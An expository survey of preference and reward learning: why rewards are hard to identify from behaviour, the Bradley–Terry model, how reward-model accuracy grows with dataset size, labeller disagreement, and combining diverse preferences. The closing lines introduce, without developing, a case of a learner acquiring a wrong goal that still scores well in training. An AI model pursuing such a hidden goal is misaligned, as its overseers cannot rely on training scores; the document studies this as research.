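The explanation that a person wants exactly what he does may even be simpler than the true one. Any program that produces a planner and a reward function can also produce his policy, by running the planner on the reward function. The shortest program for the policy is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the shortest program for any explanation of his behaviour. Turning the policy into the explanation "he wants whatever he does" takes only a few more instructions, so that explanation is always about as simple as the simplest one. The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify which parts of his behaviour are errors, and the policy doesn't contain that information.

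The theorem doesn't rule out that a particular learner with a particular notion of simplicity might still happen to choose well. "A few instructions" means a fixed number of bits that depends on the programming language, and two explanations that differ by a fixed number of bits are not exactly tied. But a preference for simplicity doesn't guarantee a good choice, and neither can more behaviour, because the competing explanations all imply the same behaviour.

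### Assumptions that break the tie

People routinely interpret one another's behaviour without this trouble because they assume that others mostly try to get what they want and fail in familiar ways. Someone who watches a beginner lose at chess assumes that she was trying to win and made mistakes, not that she was playing skilfully to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann don't deny that such assumptions work, but they argue that a learner needs some assumption about what counts as a mistake and can't get one from behaviour alone.

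The most direct reply is to state the assumptions explicitly. *Learning the preferences of ignorant, inconsistent agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) builds a form of hyperbolic discounting into its model of choice. A learner using this model can attribute the old man's choice of cake to impatience and his plan to avoid the bakery to his considered view. Other researchers have done the same for people's attitudes to risk. Such models exclude the man who always does what is worst for him, because that isn't one of the errors they allow.

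The learner then depends on the list being complete. If the old man forgets things and the list doesn't include forgetfulness, the learner has to infer that he wanted to go without bread every time he forgot a loaf. Even a complete list doesn't tell the learner which of his conflicting preferences to satisfy. Under hyperbolic discounting, what he wants at the window conflicts with what he wanted the evening before, and somebody has to decide which preference the cook should serve. Most people would choose the one he had when he planned ahead, but his behaviour doesn't establish that this is the right choice.

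A learner can also discover people's errors by watching them in tasks where it already knows what they want. Suppose the old man plays cards for money, and the cook is sure that he wants to win. She can see that he overrates long shots and gets careless when he is tired. When she later watches him shop, she can allow for both errors. The card games also let her rule out the possibility that he wants the opposite of what he chooses, since he would then play to lose.

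This approach requires that somebody know the reward in the first set of tasks and that people make the same kinds of errors in the second set, and behaviour can't establish either. The second condition may fail if, for example, a man is reckless with small stakes but cautious with his health. Shah and colleagues (2019) tested whether a learner could acquire the model of choice from data in this way. According to Skalse and Abate, Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the model of choice and the reward in separate steps raises considerable practical difficulties.

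Another option is to collect a different kind of evidence. While the lane still leads to the bakery, the cook could ask the old man whether he would prefer the main road or a lane that went straight to the café. He would choose the main road under A and the lane under B. A comparison can include options he has never had, so one honest answer would distinguish A from B, which no number of mornings spent watching him could do.

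But his answer is also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to comparisons too. Someone who always does what is worst for him would name the option he likes less. Learning from comparisons therefore requires assuming that a person who calmly compares two options usually names the one he prefers. That assumption is easier to get right than one about all the ways he might mismanage a whole morning.

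Comparisons narrow down the reward function more than demonstrations do, at least in theory. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) note in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* that in the usual model, where one number measures how good each option is, comparisons determine the reward function except for an added constant. They then consider people with conflicting goals, such as speed and safety in driving. Someone comparing a fast, risky trip with a slow, safe one may be unable to say that either is better.

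Researchers often discard such answers. Drago and colleagues keep them and let people choose among four: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they can't be compared. The last answer shows where a person's aims conflict, but it also makes learning harder. With several aims, the answers leave more than an added constant undetermined. Drago and colleagues also prove that, with two or more aims, no model that meets their basic requirements for interpreting the four answers gives a *convex* training problem, meaning one in which a learner that keeps improving its fit is sure to reach the best one. Their limit on the learner's error therefore includes a part that doesn't vanish.

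*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* combines demonstrations and comparisons to learn what each value means in a given setting and how much weight an agent puts on it. Besides the firefighters in the first section, the study tested the method on drivers choosing routes through a simulated road network based on Shanghai's. The drivers' values were correlated, which made the weights harder to learn. If the fastest route is nearly always the cheapest, a driver who cares only about time behaves almost exactly like one who cares only about money, and they can be told apart only in the unusual case where one route is faster and another is cheaper.

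## What more preference comparisons buy a reward model

Chatbot developers collect preference comparisons, usually by showing someone two answers to the same prompt, and train a reward model on the results. The datasets have grown from hundreds of comparisons to tens of millions. How much the extra data helps depends on what people are comparing and how carefully they judge.

### From choices to scores

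Most reward models rely on a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score r and assumes that a person chooses A over B with probability

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp(x) is e raised to the power x. This is the Boltzmann model of mistakes from the previous section, applied to a choice between two options.

Suppose the cook's reward model gives leek soup a score of 2 and tomato soup a score of 1. It then predicts that the old man will choose leek with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1)), or 73%. The *loss* for a comparison is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to his choice. The loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if he picks leek and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if he picks tomato.

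Training changes the scores to reduce the average loss. Each adjustment is proportional to the probability the model gave the option that wasn't chosen, so picking tomato moves the scores nearly three times as far as picking leek. With a step size of 0.1, one choice of tomato lowers the leek score to 1.93 and raises the tomato score to 1.07, which reduces the predicted probability of leek from 73% to 70%. In practice, the scores come from a language model that reads the prompt and the answer and outputs a single number. Adjusting the model for one comparison also changes its scores for similar answers, so it can score answers that nobody has compared.

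The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. The added constant from the previous section therefore stays undetermined for each prompt, so a score of 2 doesn't mean that a soup is good.

The formula can also be wrong about how people choose. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that training then leads to the scores that come closest to matching the true choice probabilities. In a simulation where scores could reproduce the probabilities exactly, increasing the number of comparisons from 128 to 131,072 reduced the average error in the predicted probabilities from 6.9 percentage points to 2.8. Where no scores could reproduce them exactly, the same increase reduced the error only from 10.2 points to 6.6, and part of the remaining error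 would remain with any amount of data.

### From 900 comparisons to 26 million

In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about 900 comparisons of short video clips. In 2020, Nisan Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI used about 65,000 comparisons to train a model to summarise online posts. For InstructGPT, the 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, labellers ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 comparisons. Anthropic released about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness the same year, and Meta collected more than 1.4 million for Llama 2 in 2023.

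Since then the datasets have diverged. Nvidia's *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) released 40,476 comparisons, all labelled by people. There were more than 6,400 annotators, and three to five of them judged each pair. They could search the internet but not consult a chatbot, and those who judged code or science needed relevant work experience or a degree.

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million preference pairs from over 40 public collections and kept 26 million for training. Fewer than 1.1 million pairs went through the stages that involved people. Even in those stages, language models labelled most of the training data, and the human labels served mainly to test the reward model and to give the language models examples to follow. Models alone vetted the other 25 million or so.

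A third approach is to use judgements that people have already made for other reasons. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) took 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange and counted the one with more net votes as preferred. The votes were all human, but people were voting on individual answers and weren't asked to compare two.

### How accuracy changes with size

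The usual measure of a reward model is its *held-out accuracy*, the share of comparisons outside the training data where it scores the preferred answer higher. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 50%.

Wang and colleagues at Alibaba, who built *WorldPM*, trained a large language model on three existing datasets of different sizes. They also trained it on the forum votes first, then on the smallest dataset.

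| What the test asks for | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs | Forum votes, then 7,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The correct answer to a maths problem | 70% | 73% | 79% | 77% |
| The sound answer over a polished but wrong or irrelevant one | 83% | 87% | 88% | 90% |
| The answer that people voted for in a chatbot contest | 65% | 65% | 68% | 67% |
| The less harmful answer | 69% | 70% | 60% | 70% |

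On an easy test of ordinary chat, a model trained on 7,000 comparisons scored 98%, and using 800,000 added less than half a point. On maths, more data clearly helped. On harm, the model trained on the largest dataset did worst by nine points. The datasets also differ in their prompts and labellers (GPT-4 labelled the middle one), so size can't fully explain any row. Still, the bottom row shows that a model trained on a hundred times as many comparisons can be worse at judging a question about values.

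Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, varied the number of comparisons while keeping their source fixed. A large reward model labelled every comparison in place of a person. Smaller models were trained on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons, with 300 per prompt, so the smallest dataset covered only two prompts. For each of 128 new prompts, each smaller model then selected the answer it rated highest from up to 8,192 candidates, and the large model scored the selected answers. Selecting from too many candidates can lead to worse answers, so Aouad and colleagues used the number of candidates that gave the best results.

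The improvement over a random answer grew roughly as the square root of ln M, where M is the number of comparisons. On that curve, going from 150,000 to 300,000 comparisons gains about three quarters as much as going from 600 to 1,200, but takes 250 times as many additional labels.

The theory behind the curve assumes that the quality of each answer is a random draw from a normal distribution. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers and give no information about any others, so the learner can't be expected to do better than the best of those 2M. The best of n draws lies at most about √(2 ln n) standard deviations above the average. If every answer suited every prompt, this would limit the gain to about 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, an increase of 37% for 500 times the data.

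For the smallest model, the square-root curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the results and a logarithmic curve for 99.0%, so the exact shape is uncertain. A straight line accounted for only 57%. The pattern held when Aouad and colleagues added random noise that reversed a third of the labels. But all the labels were based on a single consistent set of scores, which real labellers may not have.

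More data may not help at all if nobody checks it. In an early version of Liu and colleagues' Skywork project, adding 12 million unchecked pairs did not improve on the starting model, while adding checked pairs kept raising its average score. A model trained on about 290,000 checked pairs beat the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times its size. A model trained on just 40,000 human-labelled comparisons from Nvidia scored 82.4% on RM-Bench, which tests whether a reward model notices small errors. That was over ten points better than earlier reward models. Skywork's best model of the standard design scored 92.8% with over 600 times as many pairs, though it started from a much smaller language model.

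The starting model matters too. Liu and colleagues trained four versions of the language model Qwen3 on the same 26 million pairs. The smallest averaged 61% on a test called RewardBench 2, and the largest, about 13 times its size, averaged 78%.

### Facts, style and values

*WorldPM* separates different kinds of comparison most clearly. As the number of forum votes grew to 15 million, models of every size got better at rejecting answers that were well written but wrong, incomplete or off topic. On questions with a checkable answer, the largest model improved steadily, the middle one improved on some tests and got worse on others, and the smallest didn't improve on any. On subjective comparisons, which tested how well the models predicted the preferences of people or GPT-4, no model kept improving with more data.

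Style explains part of this plateau. Early in training, the models relied heavily on answer length. One chose correctly in 82% of cases where voters had preferred the longer answer, but in only 57% where they had preferred the shorter. More data raised the second figure without lowering the first. The models thus became less biased towards long answers, which can lower their scores on some of the subjective tests, where longer answers are favoured. Correcting for length and formatting changed the results considerably for crowd votes and GPT-4's judgements, but hardly at all for trained annotators. Even after the correction, more forum votes didn't help, and Wang and colleagues don't settle why.

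The plateau may be specific to forum votes. The Skywork model correctly predicted 77% of people's votes between chatbots, while a predecessor of the same size, trained on about 80,000 pairs, predicted 62%. So predictions of subjective judgements can improve with more comparisons, if the added comparisons are suitable.

Reward models can also favor style over facts. In the hardest part of RM-Bench, the wrong answer is better presented than the right one. An earlier Skywork model that scored 94% on the older RewardBench test chose correctly only 42% of the time on this part, which is worse than guessing. The 2025 model scored 86.5%. RewardBench had become a poor measure because the top models scored above 95% on it and, as Wang and colleagues at Nvidia point out, the formatting of some answers revealed whether they were correct.

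RewardBench 2, which Saumya Malik and colleagues released in 2025, is harder. It uses new prompts written by people, and the reward model must pick the best of several answers. The table compares the Skywork model with its predecessor.

| Category | About 80,000 pairs | 26 million pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 70% | 85% |
| Following precise instructions | 43% | 66% |
| Maths | 63% | 78% |
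| Safety | 93% | 97% |
| Staying on topic | 96% | 98% |
| Handling several equally good answers | 74% | 81% |

The big gains are in facts, maths and instructions. Safety scores were already close to their ceiling at 80,000 pairs, so this test can show little about how more data affects judgements about harm. A high score also doesn't show how the model would judge requests unlike those in the test.

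### How often labellers agree

Disagreement between labellers limits how accurate any reward model can be. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the crowdworkers who labelled its 2022 data about 63% of the time.

Suppose labellers are interchangeable and two of them agree on 73% of pairs. Even a model that always knew the majority view could then match a single labeller's choices at most 84% of the time. If the same fraction q of labellers prefers the more popular answer in every pair, two random labellers agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which equals 0.73 when q is 0.84. If q varies from pair to pair, the limit is lower. Labellers with different values aren't interchangeable, which raises separate problems.

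Liu and colleagues found that labels agreed with human judgement more often on objective pairs than on subjective ones. People working alone agreed with it on 81% of objective pairs and 76% of subjective ones, and language models working alone agreed on 75% and 63%. The full procedure, which combined people and models and showed the models similar human-labelled examples, reached 93% and 84%.

Nvidia's data looks more consistent than any of these. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its annotators scored 0.89. But Wang and colleagues kept only the three closest judgements of each pair and dropped the pair if even those differed widely. The statistic also penalises small disagreements, such as "better" against "slightly better", less than large ones. The score therefore describes the cleaned dataset, and people would agree less about a random pair of answers.

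### Margin and connectivity

A model can learn different amounts from two datasets of the same size and quality. Pukdee and colleagues trained a simple reward model on 10,000 comparisons from each of four public collections and tested all four versions on the same prompts. Accuracy ranged from 74% to 82%. They attribute such differences to two properties of the data.

The first is the *margin*, the difference between the true scores of two options. If leek soup has a true score of 2 and tomato soup 1, the cook can misjudge the difference by up to 1 and still rank them correctly. If the difference is 0.1, she needs an estimate ten times as precise.

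The second is *connectivity*, which measures how well the comparisons in the data link the options that the model will have to compare later. If the old man has compared leek with tomato and tomato with pea, the cook can work out how leek compares with pea. But if he has only compared soups with soups and puddings with puddings, she can't learn whether he would rather have soup or pudding, even from a million more such comparisons. For a model that treats the dishes as a plain list, connectivity in this case is zero. A model with some knowledge of food might still infer how soups compare with puddings, because connectivity depends on which scoring rules the learner considers possible.

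Pukdee and colleagues prove that, if the true scoring rule is among those the learner considers, then for any threshold k,

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − D·C / (k²λ)

where λ is the connectivity, D is a constant, and C shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, typically as one over its square root. Under this guarantee, halving the connectivity takes four times as many comparisons to make up for.

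The four collections fit the theory loosely. The two safety collections had the lowest connectivity to the test, which was about general requests, and the lowest accuracy. The most accurate collection had the second-highest connectivity and the largest margins. But four collections are few, and the less connected of the two safety collections did slightly better. In simulations, low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee good accuracy.

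Developers can control both properties when they generate the answers themselves. A common method is to generate N answers to a prompt, have a judge pick the best, and pair it with one of the others. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) shows that a larger N raises margins and lowers connectivity. If one answer is at least as good as 90% of the candidates and another is at least as good as 45%, the margin between them in the data grows by about ln(90/45), or 0.69, each time N rises by one. Meanwhile, mediocre answers are rarely picked as the best. The best of two random answers comes from the bottom half a quarter of the time, but the best of 16 does so only once in 65,536 times, so the data then contains almost nothing about which of two mediocre answers is better.

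In simulations, a large N was better when comparisons were few, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 beat N = 8 by up to ten points. With real prompts and a reward model as the judge, 2,048 comparisons at N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 at N = 2, and a smaller N never overtook a larger one.

Pukdee and colleagues therefore recommend a large N when human labels are scarce. That advice depends on how much work it takes to find the best of 16 answers. They say that a knockout tournament needs at most four comparisons, but it actually takes 15 comparisons over four rounds. At that rate, 2,048 tournaments would take 30,720 comparisons, more than the 8,192 they replace. A large N saves human effort only if someone can pick the best of 16 in less time than it takes to make four ordinary comparisons, which is plausible for pictures but doubtful for long answers.

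They also recommend generating answers that fall between the ones the model must tell apart. For safety, this means including many mediocre answers between the harmful and the acceptable. Adding low-scoring answers improved accuracy on a safety dataset, while adding high-scoring ones reduced it substantially.

### What labellers notice

People may split evenly between two answers because the answers are about equally good, or because the difference is hard to notice. Suppose the cook serves two soups, identical except that one contains the refined peanut oil nobody can taste. That soup could kill the old man, who is allergic to nuts, but he will choose each about half the time. From his choices, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the two soups nearly equal scores.

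Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, adds attention to the formula. The score difference that shows up in people's choices becomes

η + β·Δ

where Δ is the difference they would see on careful reflection, β is how much of it they take in, and η is any habit or bias, such as a liking for the first answer shown. With the peanut oil, Δ is huge and β is zero.

The number of labels needed rises steeply as β falls. Suppose the true difference Δ is 1, there is no bias, and the learner must identify the better option with 95% confidence. By Xing's lower bound, it needs at least four labels if people perceive the whole difference (β = 1), about 325 if they perceive a tenth of it (β = 0.1), and about 32,400 if they perceive a hundredth (β = 0.01). For small differences, the number grows as 1/(β²Δ²).

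Those figures assume the learner knows there is no bias. If β, Δ and η are all unknown, the choices reveal only the combined quantity η + β·Δ, and more labels of the same kind can't separate its parts. This is another failure of identifiability, and it affects comparisons even if people never deliberately choose the worse option.

Uneven attention can also give the wrong option the highest score even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose A is better than B and B is better than C, and the learner sees each pair equally often. People choose A over B 60% of the time, A over C 60% of the time, and B over C 88% of the time, because C's flaw is obvious only next to B. No set of scores fits all three figures. The best fit gives B the highest score, since its large win over C outweighs its narrow loss to A.

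Real votes show a mild version of this inconsistency. Xing analysed 15,001 votes between 32 chatbots on the public site Chatbot Arena and found that about 4.2% of the variation in the results was circular, meaning that no single ranking score could produce it. Chance alone would give about 2.5% and would rarely produce a gap that large (p = 0.008). The inconsistency barely affected how well scores predicted votes. It may also have come from pooling different people and prompts, so it is weak evidence about attention.

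An experiment from the Skywork project fits the attention account better. Liu and colleagues had the same annotators check similar batches of comparisons in three ways. When the annotators saw only the conversation and the two answers, the reward model's average score rose by 0.4 points. When they also had notes on what a good answer to that prompt should contain, it rose by 1.1. With search engines, chatbots and a strict procedure for checking facts and running code, it rose by 3.2. The batches differed by up to 0.6 points, so only the last gain stands out clearly.

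Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In a laboratory study, 25 participants made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The same difference in angle influenced some participants' choices six times as strongly as others', which for small differences would mean a 36-fold gap in the number of labels needed. A single choice revealed almost nothing about the size of the difference, but response times were more informative, falling from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds when they differed most. Judging bars is much simpler than judging a chatbot's advice, and a quick decision about advice could also mean that someone missed a problem in it. But collecting the data would add little cost, since annotation platforms usually record decision times already.

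## When the people comparing outputs disagree

Two labellers who choose different answers may both have judged carefully but want different things. A reward model trained on everyone's pooled comparisons gives each answer one score, as if a single person had made all the choices. This loses information about who wants what and how strongly, and collecting more comparisons of the same kind doesn't recover it.

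### What pooled comparisons hide

Suppose the cook stops working for the old man and starts at a canteen with 100 diners. Sixty of them prefer leek soup to tomato by 1 point on some common scale, and forty prefer tomato by 4 points. Each diner writes their preferred soup on an unsigned slip, and leek is on 60% of the slips. Yet tomato is better by a point on average, since (60 × 1 − 40 × 4)/100 = −1.

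Other canteens would produce the same slips.

| Diners | Slips for leek | Better soup on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 prefer leek by 1, 40 prefer tomato by 4 | 60% | Tomato, by 1 |
| 60 prefer leek by 4, 40 prefer tomato by 1 | 60% | Leek, by 2 |
| 100 waver, and each picks leek 60% of the time | 60% | Leek, by 0.4 |
| 20 prefer leek by 1, 80 don't care and toss a coin | 60% | Leek, by 0.2 |

The 0.4 in the third row comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. The fourth row shows a problem discussed in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026). When people have to pick one of two options, those with no preference can look like people who disagree. With a million slips, the cook could estimate the 60% very precisely, but she still couldn't tell which canteen she works in.

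If people sometimes pick the soup they like less, their mistakes give some information about how strong their preferences are, because people make more of them when they hardly care. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the sixty people in the first row would pick leek 73% of the time and the forty would pick tomato 98% of the time, so leek's share would fall to 45%. But leek's share would also be 45% in a canteen where forty people prefer leek by 4 and sixty prefer tomato by 2.3, and there leek is better on average.

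*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that this problem is general. If there are at least two types of people, and their choice probabilities vary continuously with their scores, no amount of anonymous data can reliably show which option has the highest average score. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) points out that it is unclear whether standard training methods satisfy users even on average.

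With enough data, standard training ranks answers by how often they beat the alternatives in the dataset. This can favour an answer that nobody likes much. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, a third of people love long summaries (4 points, against 1 for medium and 0 for short), a third love short ones just as much, and a third slightly prefer medium ones (1 point, against 0 for the others). Long and short summaries each average 1.33 points, and medium ones average 1. Medium summaries still rank first, because they win 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others.

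The ranking can also depend on which alternatives the developers included. Shirali and colleagues estimated the scores of American political groups from 1,519 survey questions. For 306 of the questions, changing how often each option appeared in comparisons could change the ranking even if people's opinions stayed the same. For 136 of those, it could change the winner.

It helps to know which answers came from the same labeller. If the cook asks every diner twice and keeps each person's two slips together, 60% will name leek both times in the first canteen, but only 36% in the third and 40% in the fourth. She can then distinguish disagreement from wavering and indifference. The first two canteens still look the same, because the answers of diners who never make mistakes don't show how strongly they feel. For people who do make mistakes, Shirali and colleagues use such pairs of answers to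 estimate how much preferences vary and to partly correct the training.

If one member of every type answers every question, enough data determines the average preference exactly. Suppose five diners represent the first canteen and choose by the Bradley–Terry formula. Three prefer leek by 1, and two prefer tomato by 4. The odds of all five picking leek rather than all five picking tomato are e^(1+1+1−4−4), or e^(−5). The exponent is the sum of their preferences for leek, so dividing it by five gives the average, −1. However, all five would agree only about 2% of the time.

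Shirali and colleagues prove that this waste is hard to avoid in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the chatbot directly to make preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones. With more than three types of people, a training rule of the usual form is sure to find the policy that is best on average only if it discards every comparison on which the types disagree. The alternative is to train a reward model for each type and average the scores, which uses all the data but takes more computing and storage.

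### Why a third option helps

Pooled comparisons also hide which preferences tend to occur together in the same person. Suppose the canteen adds a creamy leek soup, and the diners split evenly between any two of the three soups. Half the diners might prefer both leek soups to tomato while the other half prefer tomato to both, or liking one soup might have nothing to do with liking another. Every pairwise comparison would come out at 50% in either case.

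Now the cook asks everyone to name the best of the three soups. In the first case, tomato gets half the votes and each leek soup gets a quarter. In the second, each soup gets a third. The third option helps because a diner who names tomato has made two judgements, that tomato beats plain leek and that it beats creamy leek. How often the same person makes both depends on how the preferences are correlated, and an anonymous pairwise slip records only one judgement.

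*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a population whose scores follow a normal distribution. With three or more options, infinitely many combinations of averages and correlations fit the same pairwise data, however much of it there is. Best-of-three choices determine the combination, except for the unit and zero point of the scores. *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for users who each give only a limited number of judgments. Pairwise comparisons can't identify these users' hidden preferences even with infinitely many users, but rankings of three or more outputs can.

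The number of best-of-three choices needed grows roughly with the square of the number of options, because every pair of options has to appear together often enough. A hundred soups make 4,950 pairs. For a chatbot, every answer to every prompt is a separate option, so a learner could never cover all the pairs and would have to generalise from similar answers. The guarantee is also very loose. If the rarest ordering of any three options becomes half as common, the number of choices proven to be enough grows by a factor of at least 17 million.

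In simulations where all options were equally popular on average but tastes were strongly correlated, a model trained on pairs predicted people's further choices 50% of the time, no better than guessing. A model trained on best-of-three choices got 79% right. The gains on real data were much smaller. For sushi preferences, accuracy was 68% with best-of-three choices, 65% with pairs, and 66% for a model that ignored correlations. For films, the model trained on best-of-three choices did about as well as the one that ignored correlations. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues attribute this to large differences in how popular the items were overall.

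Correlations can still matter when someone chooses a set of options. For a menu of two kinds of sushi, the model that ignored correlations picked fatty tuna and ordinary tuna, which largely please the same people. The best-of-three model picked tuna and sea urchin, which people tend to love or hate. More people found their favourite on that second menu.

### More values, more samples

How much more data does a learner need when there are more values to learn? Im and Li (2025), in *Can DPO Learn Diverse Human Values?*, give an answer for a simplified setting. A model sees statements that express K different values, such as aversion to risk, and learns from Q examples of each whether to agree or disagree. In the model's internal representation, all statements share a common component, and each value varies along its own independent direction. Training stops after a limited number of steps.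 Under these and some further conditions, the error rate on new statements from the same distribution is, with high probability, at most

2KQ² · e^(−Q/45)

For an error rate below 5%, the bound requires about 880 examples per value when K = 10, 995 when K = 100 and 1,108 when K = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in the number of values adds only about 115 examples per value, but the total still rises from about 8,800 to 1.1 million because every value needs its own examples.

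With 10 values and 500 examples of each, the upper bound on the error rate is 7,500%, so it guarantees nothing. A real model might still do well with far fewer examples.

In their experiments, Im and Li used a collection of personas, each with 500 statements that fit it and 500 that don't. They trained the language model Llama 3.1 on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 personas at a time. With more personas, the model learned more slowly to separate the right response from the wrong one, on both training and test statements. Test error rose almost in a straight line with the number of personas, for Llama and for two other models. The personas' representations also had roughly the assumed structure, with a large shared component and nearly independent differences.

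These results concern variety more than disagreement. If each value has its own independent direction, learning one doesn't require unlearning another. But when two diners give opposite answers about the same soup, more examples per value won't resolve the conflict unless the learner knows which diner gave each answer.

### Placing a new person among known tastes

A learner that records who made each choice could train a separate reward model for every person, but most people won't make thousands of comparisons. *PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each person's preferences are a mixture of a few prototypes. One diner's preferences might be 70% "hearty" and 30% "spicy". The model uses everybody's data to learn the prototypes and a shared measure of how similar answers are, so for a new person it has to learn only the mixing weights.

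The main test used pairs of summaries of online posts. After 10 comparisons from each new person, the model predicted their further choices with 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for people in the training data. An earlier personalised method reached 55% on new people. With 20 comparisons each, accuracy for new people matched that for people in the training data.

But the preferences in this test were artificial. A majority always preferred the longer summary and a minority the shorter one, and the model had two prototypes. The ten comparisons only had to show which group a person belonged to, and one error-free answer can do that. On real choices between generated images, the method scored 70.5%, compared with 68.0% for the best earlier model trained on an older version of the data. Even a version with a single prototype could beat earlier models, so the improvement isn't evidence that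 the method learned how people differ. Chen and colleagues suspect that such datasets contain little real diversity, partly because labellers often follow strict rubrics.

The theory explains why a new person can supply so few comparisons. The number needed per person grows with the number of prototypes, not with D, the length of the list of numbers that represents each answer. But the guarantee requires training data from at least on the order of D² people. If D is 1,000, that is about a million people, though the experiments needed far fewer.

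The prototypes must already cover whatever the new person cares about. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for people whose tastes aren't a mixture of the known ones. Suppose the canteen's prototypes are "likes leek" and "likes tomato", and a diner with a nut allergy arrives. Ten comparisons will still give him a pair of weights, but no pair can represent the allergy.

### Recording who made each judgement

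Many preference datasets can't support this kind of analysis. Anthropic's comparisons from 2022 came from 115 people, but the released data don't show who made each judgment. PRISM, a 2024 dataset with 1,500 participants from many backgrounds, does show this, but no two people judged the same conversation.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, released a larger dataset called Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 identified annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Two thirds of the comparisons are not in English. The median annotator made 67 comparisons. At least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how opinions differ on the same prompt. Annotators also explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons.

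Zhang and colleagues surveyed 15,000 people in several countries. Participants chose among answers to everyday requests, some written to express traditional or secular values, others to stress security or self-expression. Preferences varied widely within every country. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. Nearly all the models' English answers leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and they covered only 41% of people's preferences.

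Identifying the annotators can't fix this, because people can only choose among the answers they are shown. If someone writes "I'm struggling with a loss" and all four candidate answers are secular, her choice can't show that she wanted one that drew on her faith. On average, a set of four answers sampled in the usual way included a traditional one only 15% of the time. When the researchers asked a model to write four answers "that represent diverse values", the figure rose to 60%.

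They also tested whether the variety of candidate answers affects what a model can learn. A GPT-4o judge picked the answer that best fitted a given value, and they trained other models on its choices. With the original PRISM answers, which came from 21 models, the trained models beat their untrained versions about half the time, no better than chance. With deliberately varied answers from a single model, they won about 70–90% of the time. This shows that varied answers make a preference learnable. It doesn't show that the trained models satisfied real people, because the same judge chose the training answers and scored the results.

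Summary statistics can hide disagreement too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares crowdworkers' and screened experts' judgments of the same answers from six chatbots. The two groups disagreed on 9.2% of the items by one count, and on 2.5% to 29.8% by others, yet they ranked the six chatbots identically. With ten chatbots, the same amount of disagreement would change the ranking 86% of the time.

### Deciding whose preference counts

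Even if the cook knew every diner's scores exactly, she would still have to decide what to serve. In the first canteen, majority rule picks leek and the highest average picks tomato. If ninety people preferred leek by 1 point and ten preferred tomato by 4, both rules would pick leek, but a rule that minimises the largest loss to any one person would pick tomato. Choosing between these rules is a question of fairness, which more data about the diners' preferences won't settle.

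Researchers often handle disagreement as a separate step. Chidambaram and colleagues first infer the types of user and train a model for each, then combine the models to limit the largest regret for any type. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares such a set of models to a committee, with a further rule for deciding which behaviour to use.

Statistics does constrain which rules for combining people's scores make sense. As with a single agent, comparisons determine each person's scores only up to an added constant. A rule that picks the soup whose least happy diner is happiest depends on those constants, because adding 10 points to all of one diner's scores can change who is least happy, and so which soup wins, without changing any of her choices. Shirali and colleagues prove that, among rules that combine people's scores for one option at a time, only weighted averages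 avoid this problem. Regret also avoids it, by comparing each soup with the diner's own favourite.

Averaging also involves an ethical assumption. In the Bradley–Terry model, a preference of 4 points means choosing tomato 98% of the time, so the model measures how strongly people feel by how consistently they choose. A diner who cares a great deal but answers inconsistently will count for less than one who cares little but always gives the same answer. Shirali and colleagues favour equal weights by default, but they call the choice of rule a social and policy question and note that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

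Personalisation avoids some of these conflicts, since the cook can make both soups. It doesn't help when one decision affects everyone, such as whether to allow nuts in the kitchen. Shirali and colleagues also suggest that a single shared policy may be better when a widely accepted standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

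## When a good training score hides the wrong goal

A learner can earn a high training score without acquiring the intended goal, even when everyone agrees on what it should do and every score is correct. It may instead acquire another goal that earns the same score in training. The best-known example comes from a video game, and in 2026 researchers reported something similar in a large language model.

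### The coin at the end of the level

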